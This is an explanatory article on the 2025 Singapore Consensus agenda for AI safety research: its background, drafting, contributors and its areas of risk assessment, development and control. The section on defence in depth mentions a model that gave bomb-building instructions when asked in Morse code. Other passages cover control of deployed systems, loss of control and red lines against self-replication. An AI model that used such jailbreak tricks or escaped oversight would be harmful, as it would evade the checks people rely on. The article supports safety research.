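# The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities

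## Background: AI safety research and Singapore's approach before 2025

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is an agenda for technical research on AI safety. More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to discuss a draft, and the organisers published the result on 8 May. This first edition (the 2025 report) divides research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. A revised edition (the 2026 report) followed in July 2026.

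### General-purpose AI and technical safety research

The agenda deals only with general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks or that developers can adapt to do them. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a scientific review backed by about 30 governments. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, is the trained program at the core of a product. A system, such as the ChatGPT app that ran on GPT-4, combines one or more models with other parts like a user interface or a content filter.

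The category includes more than chatbots. A model that handles only text can belong to it, and so can one that does many different tasks within a single field, such as structural biology. The 2025 report also includes agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision, for example by operating a computer. A program that only plays chess does not qualify. The term also differs from artificial general intelligence, which usually refers to a possible future AI that equals humans at nearly all mental work.

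The safety of such systems is hard to establish for two reasons. First, developers train a model on a large volume of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the resulting program is largely opaque even to them. Second, the same model may be used for tasks as different as giving medical advice and checking software for security flaws, so nobody can list in advance all the situations in which it should be tested. Technical safety research, which aims to address these problems, includes measuring what a model can do, training it to behave as intended, working out what happens inside it (interpretability) and building tools that detect bad behaviour once people are using it.

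AI policy research covers questions such as who should pay when a system causes harm or what a company must disclose to a regulator. Devising a test of whether a model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack is technical work, while deciding whether a company may release such a model is a matter of policy. Song and colleagues leave out policy research and say that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient for AI safety.

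Governments do much of their technical work on AI safety through AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and Japan followed in February 2024. In May 2024, Singapore gave the role to its Digital Trust Centre, a research centre founded at Nanyang Technological University in 2022. At a summit in Seoul the same month, governments agreed to link their institutes in a network. The European Union and ten countries, mostly Western states and their Asian partners, were members, but China was not.

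### The framework of May 2024

By then, Singapore had set out its own view of what safety research should do. On 30 May 2024, its deputy prime minister, Heng Swee Keat, launched a governance framework for generative AI, which produces text, images or other media, as The Nation reported in *S'pore launches new governance framework for generative AI*. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which both promotes and regulates Singapore's digital industry, wrote the framework with the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore set up to develop open-source tools for testing AI. They had released a draft for international comment in January, and were building on a 2019 framework for older, predictive kinds of AI.

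The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) has nine dimensions: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, safety and alignment research and development, and AI for the public good. Most of these concern what companies and regulators should do with existing methods, but the eighth, on research, is based on the premise that those methods are insufficient.

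In its framework, the AI Verify Foundation first cites the limitations of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which it calls the primary method for aligning models with human values, but it does not specify them. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers then train the model towards the answers people prefer. One limitation, according to Bengio, is that when the human judges are fallible, training may reward a model for making its errors harder to spot. The foundation also says that large models lack interpretability and that their results may not be consistently reproducible. It concludes that people's ability to align and control generative AI has to keep pace with the technology's risks. It counts bias and "hallucination" (confident falsehoods) as present risks and expects catastrophic ones in future.

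The framework then divides research into two broad areas, whose names come from a 2023 survey of the field by Ji and colleagues. "Forward alignment" means developing models that are better aligned in the first place. The framework's example is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI system provides the feedback according to parameters that humans define. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is one version. The hope is that this method will make feedback cheaper and better and lead to scalable oversight, meaning ways for weaker overseers to supervise more capable systems. The foundation warns that this method too has drawbacks. In a footnote, it adds robustness, or how a model performs in unfamiliar settings or under attack, explaining that a model must be safe as well as aligned.

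"Backward alignment" comes after training, when evaluators check whether the model has turned out as intended. They test for abilities that nobody deliberately built in, and the foundation lists self-replication without human help and long-term planning as examples worth catching early. They also use mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's behaviour to particular structures in its neural network so that researchers can find the source of a problem. The framework covers the monitoring of systems already in use mainly outside this scheme, chiefly under incident reporting.

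The AI Verify Foundation calls more funding for this research "a no-regrets move", but considers it harder to get results into use quickly. To do that, it wants someone to map the many research directions and methods systematically and then apply them in concert. It observes that AI companies were doing most alignment research, and it welcomes the new institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore because they could bring in public resources, including computing power and access to models. Because talent and money remain scarce, it says countries should use the map to decide together which areas matter most. The aim is to have safety and evaluation methods ready before the models that need them.

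The dimension takes up one page. It contains no map or ranking, and it does not say who should convene the countries meant to choose. The 2025 report can be read as an attempt to supply what is missing.

Singapore had already tried a way of building consensus at the first Singapore Conference on AI, which the government and the Topos Institute, a research organisation, held from 4 to 6 December 2023. According to the Topos Institute's *SCAI* (2024), 42 delegates cut a list of 170 questions to 12 and wrote a 74-page report on them. For each question, they had to state the assumptions behind it and how to recognise progress. The organisers wanted agreement on the problems before anyone proposed solutions.

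SCAI covered much more than safety. The Singapore government's *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023) lists 12 questions, on topics ranging from education and scientific discovery to fair competition and disinformation. Only a few concern safety directly, including how to evaluate it and how to reduce catastrophic risks and ongoing harms. The question about risks and harms is worded to acknowledge that opinions differ on how severe and how probable the risks are. The guest list, which matters more for what came later, included delegates from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta as well as Peking University and the Beijing Academy of AI.

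### The International AI Safety Report

By early 2025, there was an agreed account of what researchers already knew about AI safety, which a research agenda needs. At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to support an independent scientific report on the most advanced AI. Britain, as host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it and provided a secretariat from its safety institute, as the UK government explains in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the full report on 29 January 2025.

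Ninety-six experts worked on the review, including a panel of nominees from 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. (These countries and organisations seem to be the "33 governments" that the 2025 report credits with backing the review.) China and the United States each had a nominee on the panel, and Singapore's came from IMDA. The writers had full discretion over the text, which does not commit any of the governments. They were asked to describe what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and the existing techniques for addressing them, but not to recommend policies. The series has continued with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

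Bengio and his co-writers treat some harms as well established, among them scams, fake sexual images of real people, biased output and breaches of privacy. On several other risks they found the evidence thin, for reasons that vary with the risk:

- On the manipulation of public opinion, few data existed on how common AI-driven campaigns were or whether they worked.
- On biological weapons, one AI system had sometimes beaten human experts with internet access at drawing up production plans. Real attempts would still have demanded considerable expertise and resources, and secrecy around much of the research stood in the way of a full assessment.
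- On loss of control, where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, there was broad agreement that the systems of the day lacked the necessary abilities. Opinions on the next several years ran from implausible to likely.

Methods for evaluating AI models were also weak. Evaluators relied mostly on what the review calls spot checks, which are tests of a model in particular situations. These can miss hazards, and they can overestimate or underestimate a model's abilities because tests differ from real use. Outside evaluators also lacked the time and access to models needed for a thorough assessment, and companies kept much of what they knew to themselves.

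Evidence in this field also becomes outdated quickly. Work on the review's text ended on 5 December 2024. Before the review was published, OpenAI shared early results showing that its o3 model did far better than its predecessors on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio wrote in an added note that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written. He said he had until recently thought one of the results, on abstract reasoning, was out of reach.

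The review calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on little evidence, may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for proof, the risk may emerge suddenly and leave it too late to prepare. The review gives the example of cheating with AI in schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year.

Reviewing the literature cannot resolve this dilemma, since the missing evidence is by definition not in the literature. What Bengio and his colleagues could do was mark the gaps, in the hope that this would be "a spur to further research". They list questions on which researchers broadly agree that progress would help:

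- how fast capabilities will advance, and how to measure that reliably;
- which risk thresholds (measured levels of risk or capability) should trigger protective measures;
- how policymakers can get the information that bears on public safety;
- how to assess the risks of developing and deploying these systems;
- how the models work internally;
- how to design them to behave reliably.

All the questions on the list except the third are at least partly technical, but they are as broad as whole disciplines. The list does not divide them into projects or identify which of them competing companies and countries could work on together. An agenda could do both without giving the policy advice that the review excluded.

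### Paris, and why Singapore could host both sides

The review was ready for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the third in the series that had begun at Bletchley Park. Dozens of countries, including China, signed a statement in favour of open, inclusive, safe and trustworthy AI, but the United States and Britain refused, as the BBC reported in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The US vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that policies for growth should come before safety. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

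The bland wording does not explain the refusals. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC he found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, treated the summit as a sign that AI was becoming a source of geopolitical competition instead of a reason for cooperation.

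The competition was mainly between the United States and China. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek had made a new reasoning model freely available, and shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17%. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, reads parts of Vance's speech as a veiled warning about China. Without naming the country, Vance said that taking cheap technology from authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". The rivalry mattered for safety research because a few Western countries and China did most of the world's work on general-purpose AI. Bengio had also pointed out that competing governments may invest less in reducing risk if they think it will make them fall behind.

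Singapore had strong reasons to stay on good terms with both the United States and China. One was economic. As a trading and financial hub, Singapore "must trade with all to survive", according to a country study for the Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard. The study finds that Singapore's leaders have therefore publicly refused to choose between the two countries and have looked for new policy areas where they could offer something of value to both. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the country has kept constructive ties with the American and Chinese technology industries and has earned the nickname "Digital Switzerland".

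Some of this is a small state's flattering view of itself, and neutrality alone would not bring anyone to a meeting. Singapore's record of bringing others together is better evidence. In December 2023, American companies and Chinese institutions had taken part in the same discussions. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by IMDA officials, describes a regional exercise in which people from Southeast Asia, China, India, Japan and South Korea tested advanced models for local languages and values. Singapore had also signed the Paris statement while keeping safety as a theme. At the summit, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced a pilot scheme for testing generative AI applications and a joint testing report with Japan, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*.

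The timing also helped, because the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main research meetings in machine learning, gave researchers from rival countries an ordinary professional reason to be in Singapore in late April 2025. About 8,500 people were due to attend, and Teo (2025) said in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* that the country was hosting the meeting for the first time.

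## April and May 2025: how the agenda was drafted and who took part

The meeting of 26 April was the second Singapore Conference on AI, subtitled "International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety". IMDA organised it with support from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), according to the conference's *SCAI 2025*. The first conference, in 2023, had ended with a list of questions. In her opening remarks at the second, Teo told participants they were there to "co-create a roadmap for global AI safety research".

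Teo said that AI systems had since become able to plan and carry out complex tasks, and that running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 cost over 99% less than in late 2022. She added that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, were catching up with closed ones. She also wanted the day to help turn research into policy, a broader aim than that of the scientists in charge of the text, who kept to technical questions.

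### From consultation draft to published report

An expert planning committee of eight shaped the programme and wrote the first draft. All eight worked at universities or at research institutes close to them:

- Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal;
- Stuart Russell and Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley;
- Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang at Tsinghua University in Beijing;
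- Max Tegmark at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT);
- Luke Ong at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

None of the committee's members represented a company or a government, but some had ties to one. Xue, a scholar of public policy, chaired a committee that advised the Chinese government on AI governance, and Zhang had been president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Several members also had well-known views on AI risk. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had organised the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Bengio and Russell had signed it.

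The committee based its consultation draft on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen earlier research agendas, so the draft was mostly a synthesis of existing proposals. This made agreement easier, because participants had to judge whether the committee had chosen the right problems and described them well, rather than devise a research programme in a day.

Some contributors also worked on the review. Bengio chaired it, and the conference's page on Freya Hempleman of the UK AI Safety Institute, *Freya Hempleman* (2025), lists her as international lead in the review's secretariat.

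Participants commented on the draft in writing and at the meeting. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* (2025) lists the timetable for the day. After a welcome from the hosts, Bengio gave a talk on the review and future directions for research. The next sessions were 90 minutes on how to develop trustworthy systems, an hour in groups on particular topics, 90 minutes on risk assessment and an hour on control. The final hour covered the main conclusions and closing remarks.

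The three main sessions add up to four hours, or less than two and a half minutes for each of the 100 or more people present, so most of the detailed criticism must have come in the groups or in writing. When the organisers last updated the programme, two days before the meeting, it already followed the committee's division into development, assessment and control. Participants could still change what went into each part.

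Several rounds of revision followed over the next 12 days. The report came out on 8 May, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The hurry may have been due to an upcoming roundtable of digital ministers. Teo had said she hoped the exchange would lead into the roundtable a month later, and on the day of publication the plan was to present the report to the ministers, according to MLex's *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus* (2025). Technical experts did outline the three research areas to government representatives at the roundtable, according to MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*.

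On 25 June the report also appeared as an academic paper on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work without waiting for a journal. This version lists Bengio first, whereas the May version listed Song first, so the same work can be cited under two names. The arXiv version is cited as Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

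The paper lists the eight committee members first, then Stephen Casper, Wan Sie Lee, Sören Mindermann and Vanessa Wilfred, then everyone else in roughly alphabetical order. This order suggests that those four contributed more to the text than most contributors did. Casper was a doctoral student at MIT, and Mindermann had been scientific lead of the International AI Safety Report. Lee and Wilfred worked for IMDA, so the agency probably contributed to the text as well as to the arrangements.

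### The contributors

The organisers named 113 people in the May report. *Strengthening global AI Safety* describes the group as a mix of researchers, policymakers and private-sector leaders.

The participant list included people from six American-owned developers of general-purpose AI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. At least some were senior. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Participants of SCAI 2025* (2025) lists Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, and Adam Kalai, a research scientist there.

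The Chinese contributors came from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and Concordia AI, which works on AI safety and governance. Some of them specialised in policy, including Jingren Wang of the Shanghai laboratory, whose conference page describes him as an AI policy researcher (*Jingren Wang*, 2025).

The participants included officials and staff of public bodies from Britain, Japan, South Korea, France, the European Union and Singapore. Agnes Delaborde, for example, ran the department that evaluates AI at LNE, the French national testing laboratory. Many others came from non-profit groups that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, including Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who all co-wrote the June paper.

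Counts by country are approximate because the organisers seem to have classified participants by employer. They listed Miro Plueckebaum under Britain, where he had a post at Oxford, though he had founded the Singapore AI Safety Hub. Press coverage made the group sound more senior than it was. *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025) reported that "leaders from 11 countries, including the US, China, and the EU" attended, but the participants were researchers, company staff and officials rather than heads of government, and the EU is not a country.

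No US federal agency appears among the contributors' affiliations, even though the United States had its own safety institute and officials from several of its partners in the international network contributed. Federal employees may still have attended, since officials can attend a meeting without putting their names to its report. The absence also fits the political mood after Vance's speech in Paris. The American names on the list are not evidence that the US government supported the agenda.

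Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, are missing from the list too. This matters because companies decide which tests a model must pass before release and how much to tell outsiders about the results. Staff of the American developers had a chance to object to anything in the draft they thought unworkable, but nothing on the list indicates that anyone at a Chinese company did.

The gap is smaller than it looks, because the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Beijing Academy of AI train their own large models, and Zhang knew the industry from his years at Baidu. But it still affects what people can mean when they call the report an agreement between the United States and China. The report's American supporters came from companies, universities and non-profit groups, and its Chinese supporters came from universities, state-backed laboratories and Concordia AI. Neither group had authority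 to speak for its government.

Even the link to the American companies was loose. The June paper has 86 authors, 27 fewer than the number of people named in May. Heidecke and Kalai of OpenAI are among them, but the contributors from Anthropic and Meta are not. Bengio and colleagues give no reason. The missing contributors may have disagreed with something, but there are also more ordinary possible reasons. Academic authors take responsibility for a paper's content, which people who comment on a draft need not do, and companies often have to approve what their employees publish.

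### What "consensus" means

Contributors took part in their individual capacities, so Heidecke's name does not commit OpenAI to anything, nor does Delaborde's commit France. The writers looked for research areas that contributors broadly agreed were valuable. On the Singapore Conference on AI's website, the organisers say that the report "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus" on important areas of technical research.

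Such a varied group could reach this agreement because it is modest. People can agree that a problem deserves research without agreeing on how likely the danger is, what governments should do about it or how much money the research should get. For example, someone who thinks it implausible that people will lose control of AI systems can still want a reliable test for the abilities that would make it possible, if only to show that more worried colleagues are wrong.

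The organisers published no voting results, no ranking of the research areas and no record of dissent, and the programme set aside no time for a vote. "Priorities" in the title therefore means unranked areas that the contributors considered important. Delegates at the first conference had to drop most of the questions on their list, but there is no sign of a similar limit in 2025.

Without a record of this kind, outsiders cannot tell how strongly participants supported a particular item. Research that almost everyone thought urgent looks the same in the text as research that nobody bothered to oppose. People who accept an invitation to a meeting on AI safety are also likely to think the subject important, and the organisers had set out to demonstrate a consensus rather than to test whether one existed. Still, more than 100 people from rival companies and countries allowed their names to appear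 on the result, and anyone who strongly objected had an obvious reason to withhold theirs.

Some of those involved have claimed more than this. Tegmark told Davies that governments and technology companies agreed on AI safety because it was in everyone's interest. The contributors spoke only for themselves, so they could not establish what governments and companies thought, though he may be right about their interests. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, a web page for the following year's meeting, describes the 2025 report as "a shared global understanding" of the highest-priority problems. (The page also dates the 2025 meeting to May, when the report came out.) People from 11 countries are a narrow basis for calling an understanding global, and without a ranking, readers cannot check which problems they put highest.

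Unlike the 33 governments behind the International AI Safety Report, the 11 countries are only where the agenda's contributors came from. No government had to nominate anyone or endorse the result.

In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA's officials described the report as a "living document" that would change with the technology and with comments from governments, companies and civil society. A partly different group of contributors revised it in 2026.

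Some members of the planning committee had already tried a more demanding form of agreement, in which scientists put their names to a short statement. In October 2023, Bengio, Russell, Zhang and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao began the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of small meetings, mainly between Chinese and Western scientists, that each produce such a statement. At the first meeting, in Oxfordshire, England, the signatories asked leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval or helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

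A scientist who signs one of these statements endorses its wording, while someone named in the Singapore report only took part and was willing to be listed. But few employees of an AI company could publicly demand that it spend a third of its research budget on safety, and officials would find it similarly hard to endorse limits that their governments had not adopted. The organisers in Singapore could include both groups because they asked for less.

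## The shape of the 2025 agenda and what rivals were asked to share

The contributors agreed on a list of research problems, which Song and colleagues divide into risk assessment, development and control. They based these three areas on the International AI Safety Report and matched each to a part of it, so readers can go from what researchers know about a subject to what they still need to learn.

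### The three areas and where they overlap

Risk assessment is research into how severe and how likely a possible harm is. Developers use the results to decide which risks to deal with first and whether a system has crossed a risk threshold. For example, a company might delay a release if tests showed that the model could substantially help people carry out cyberattacks.

Development follows the usual steps of safety engineering. Engineers specify how the system should behave, build it, and verify it with evidence or proof that it meets the specification. They also validate the specification and the finished system by checking that both meet the needs of users and society. A system can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users may meet a specification to give answers people approve of, but it may not be what they need.

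Control means monitoring a finished system and intervening when it misbehaves. Song and colleagues apply the term to anything from an off-switch for one system to tools for tracking models, AI-generated content and computer chips across the industry. They also include a paragraph on societal resilience (society's ability to withstand, respond to and recover from AI failures and misuse), which became a fourth area in the 2026 report.

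The Singapore Consensus draws the three areas as overlapping circles. Some assessment tools are also useful in development and control. The overlap between development and control depends on what counts as part of the system. For example, a language model might have an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. If the system is the model alone, the filter is a form of control under the paper's definitions, because it monitors the system from outside and intervenes. If the system includes the filter, building the filter is part of development.

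The diagram's caption, however, places the filter under development in the first case and under risk assessment in the second. This appears to be a mistake, because the filter blocks questions and does not measure a risk. The caption would be correct if development were Area 1 and control Area 2, so its area numbers may come from an earlier draft.

The rest of the report does not settle whether content filters belong under development or control. Song and colleagues count them among the parts of an AI system, which would put them under development. But in the section on control, they discuss a company that screens its chatbot's answers for unsafe text.

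The choice can decide whether a product passes a test. Suppose that a model answers 5% of the questions people ask it about bioweapons, and that a filter would block nine in ten of those answers, cutting the rate to 0.5%. If the specification allows 1%, the model fails on its own but passes with the filter. The lower figure is relevant for a chatbot that people can reach only through the company's website. It means little for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads one can easily disable an external filter, as Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) point out.

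### Defence in depth

Song and colleagues describe their approach as defence in depth, which means using several protective layers so that if one fails, another catches the failure. This gives less protection if the layers fail for the same reasons.

Suppose that pre-release tests, safety training and live monitoring each miss 10% of dangerous failures. If they miss them independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of failures, or 0.1%, get past all three. Now suppose that in 2% of cases a single cause defeats all three layers. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 8.2% of the remaining cases. The share of failures that get past all three is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³, or about 2%, which is roughly 20 times as high. Someone who inspected each layer separately would find the same 10% miss rate in both scenarios.

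Adding layers does not help much if they share the same weakness. A fourth such layer would reduce the rate only from 2.05% to 2.00%, whereas halving the frequency of the shared cause would reduce it to about 1.1%.

Safety training, pre-release testing and monitoring can all fail for the same reason. Song and colleagues mention a model that gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. Neither the model's safety training nor its pre-release tests had dealt with this trick, and a filter that looked for dangerous words in plain English would probably have missed it too. The three layers may also depend on the same people. A pre-release test protects nobody unless staff report a bad result and managers act on it, and a company in a hurry may neglect all three layers at once.

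The agenda includes some research that could measure this problem. Song and colleagues suggest combining several control strategies and estimating how likely the combination is to work. They also recommend studying whether safety measures still work when a component fails, a person makes a mistake or an insider interferes.

This dependence on people is one reason Song and colleagues call technical solutions necessary but not sufficient. A company needs a test before it can act on the result, but it may still choose not to act. Events since 2025 support the claim that technical solutions are not sufficient. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues judge that established methods could probably have prevented some of the past year's incidents.

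The agenda also includes questions that are not purely technical. Where to set a risk threshold, for example, depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. Song and colleagues also call for research into how institutions and norms can adapt to AI systems that act on their own, which is at least as much a question for social scientists as for engineers.

### Comparison with Singapore's 2024 framework

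The 2025 report has much in common with the research dimension of Singapore's governance framework for generative AI, which the AI Verify Foundation published a year earlier. In both, the authors say that existing science does not cover all the risks and call for more investment so that safety research can keep pace with the technology. They also have several topics in common, including interpretability, robustness, scalable oversight and tests for dangerous abilities. The main differences are as follows:

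| Subject | 2024 framework | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Main division | Building aligned models and evaluating them after training | Risk assessment, development and control after deployment |
| What the system should do | Takes human intentions and values as the aim | Treats specification as a research problem, because people disagree and change their minds |
| Training | Uses feedback from AI systems as its example | Covers training data, resistance to attack, model editing and limits on capabilities |
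| Dangerous abilities | Gives self-replication and long-term planning as examples | Adds weapons knowledge, manipulation, cyberattacks and AI research, and asks how inclined a model is to use such abilities |
| Measurement | Notes that large models may not give reproducible results | Makes the science of measurement a research topic |
| AI safety institutes | Welcomes them as a source of public resources | Gives them no particular role |
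| Reason to cooperate | Talent and money are scarce | Rivals can gain from sharing some results |

Several of the additions come from other parts of the framework, where the AI Verify Foundation treated them mainly as matters of good practice. One is the labelling of AI-generated content. The foundation observed that only the company that put a digital watermark into an image could read it, because the industry had no common standard. Song and colleagues ask for more reliable watermarks and for research into getting them into products. Another is testing by outsiders. The foundation wanted independent, accredited testers, while Song and colleagues want systems that let testers examine a model without seeing its parameters or revealing to the developer exactly which tests they run.

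Song and colleagues leave out the framework's terms "forward alignment" and "backward alignment", as well as its observation that AI companies do most alignment research. Most importantly, they omit the proposal that countries use a map of the field to choose priorities together. The 2025 report provides much of that map but no procedure for choosing priorities.

The two documents also share some wording. According to both introductions, a trusted ecosystem helps people "embrace AI with confidence" and gives "maximal space for innovation". Both also refer to "commercially driven growth" in what AI can do, and Song and colleagues' statement of their goal closely follows a sentence in the framework. The overlap probably comes from IMDA, whose staff worked on both documents.

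Even so, the 2025 report does not include the framework among its 148 references. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, by IMDA officials, connects the agenda with the OECD's principles on AI and mentions guides for Southeast Asian countries, but it does not present the agenda as a result of the framework either. The shared sentences are in the introduction and do not explain how the planning committee chose its research topics. The framework and the report both cite the survey by Ji and colleagues, which may explain some of the overlap in topics. It is therefore safest to describe the connection as continuity in Singapore's policy.

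### Areas of mutual interest

The framework's authors wanted AI safety institutes to pool their resources, which is easier among friendly countries. Song and colleagues had to make a case that would also apply to competitors. They use the term "area of mutual interest" for research and information that developers "would find it in their self-interest to share widely". The 2025 report contains five main examples, though the authors say they have not marked every case:

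- Competitors could share carefully defined risk thresholds or work on them together.
- A company or country that finds that a new system could help criminals around the world could warn others, so that they can prepare. Song and colleagues add that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model may be too sensitive to share.
- Companies and countries could collect records of serious incidents and learn from each other's failures.
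- Developers could review their risk-management frameworks, which set out how they identify and handle risks, and tell each other what works and what fails.
- Rivals could develop verification mechanisms, which let one party check another's claims. For example, hardware might show whether a country was complying with an international agreement on AI.

In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues apply the term to four more subjects. The first is filters that remove harmful material, such as instructions for making bioweapons or images of child sexual abuse, from training data. They argue that the filters are easy to share and that no developer benefits from having the material. The second is managing the risks of open-weight models, which spread across borders and no single developer can control. The third is the hardware that Song and colleagues discussed, now with the emphasis on showing who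 is running what, and how much, without exposing trade secrets. The fourth is common protocols for AI agents, for example to identify them, because these work only if most of the industry adopts them.

Rivals have different reasons to cooperate on each of these. A company that adopts a common protocol for agents benefits directly when its competitors do the same. A company that publishes an account of its own failure helps others learn from it, but may itself gain nothing and face embarrassment or a lawsuit. Even sharing a data filter may carry a risk that the 2026 report does not mention, because someone could learn from a filter that recognises dangerous laboratory instructions which ones are worth finding.

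The definition of areas of mutual interest also changed in 2026, to those in which developers "have minimal downside risks in collaborating". This is a weaker claim, because a project can be harmless to a company without being worth its time.

### Which research rivals could share

Song and colleagues base the idea of mutual interest on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, April 2025), published in the same month as the Singapore meeting. The paper examines four risks of working with a rival. Joint research might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, or help the rival in particular to catch up. It might expose sensitive information about other technology, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid. It might also let the rival do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret means of access) in shared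 software.

They considered these risks in four kinds of research where countries had begun to cooperate or prominent groups had urged them to. They concluded that countries could work together more easily on verification mechanisms and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification looked promising because the parties can limit it to agreed facts. A method for showing how much computing power a company used to train a model probably does nothing to improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this kind of verification with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others photograph their territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution. But an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may also notice how its owners protect it, and a rival that helps to design a checking tool could build in a way to cheat it. To counter such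 cheating, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly standardize existing knowledge, so sharing them reveals little. The risk is political, because countries and companies often try to shape international standards to their own advantage.

Infrastructure is harder to share because people can use it for other purposes. A computing cluster built for safety experiments could also train a dangerous model. The risk is lower for testing software such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Project Moonshot. Evaluations can also be hard to share because evaluators try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and the techniques they find may be useful to anyone. Telling models to "think step by step", for example, improved their results on many tasks. A precise test of a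 dangerous ability could also help someone trying to build a model with that ability measure their progress. These problems hardly arise with tests for bias or false statements.

Bucknall and colleagues compared the areas by reasoning, not by running an experiment or surveying officials. They say that there may be risks beyond their four, that they did not study the benefits of cooperation in each area, and that countries should not necessarily avoid the two harder ones. Song and colleagues therefore go further than the paper in saying that developers would find it in their interest to share, because that depends on benefits as well as risks. They also cite the paper to support cooperation on "certain" risk evaluations, although evaluations were among the harder areas. Their warning about methods for drawing out dangerous abilities is closer to what the paper found. The two works were not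 independent, since five of the paper's 22 authors, including Bengio, also contributed to the 2025 report.

In the 2025 report, "verification" usually means showing that a system meets its specification. Bucknall and colleagues also use it for checking treaty compliance and claims about data centres, and this sense matters most between rival countries.

There is some evidence that rivals can cooperate. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. Since 2017, Americans' foreign co-authors on AI safety papers have also come from China more often than from any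 other country, although most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author.

### The comparison with Boeing and Airbus

Song and colleagues compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on safety information and standards. They argue that AI developers have the same motive to cooperate, because no company or country benefits when AI causes an accident or helps a criminal. But rivals can all suffer from accidents and still have good reason to keep their records private, as a game with invented numbers shows.

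Two developers each decide whether to share their incident records. If neither does, each can expect to lose 5 units from accidents. If one shares, both learn something and the expected loss falls to 3 each. If both share, it falls to 1.5 each. Sharing also has a cost, which only the side that shares has to pay. The total losses for a low and a high cost are:

| | Sharing costs 1 | Sharing costs 3 |
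|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 5 each | 5 each |
| Only one shares | 4 for the one that shares, 3 for the other | 6 for the one that shares, 3 for the other |
| Both share | 2.5 each | 4.5 each |

If sharing its records adds 1 to a developer's losses, the developer does better by sharing whatever its rival does. It loses 4 instead of 5 if the rival withholds its records, and 2.5 instead of 3 if the rival shares them. If sharing adds 3, the developer does better by withholding, losing 5 instead of 6 if the rival withholds and 3 instead of 4.5 if the rival shares. Both developers therefore withhold and lose 5 each, although they would lose only 4.5 each if both shared. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With these accident losses, it arises whenever sharing adds between 2 and 3.5.

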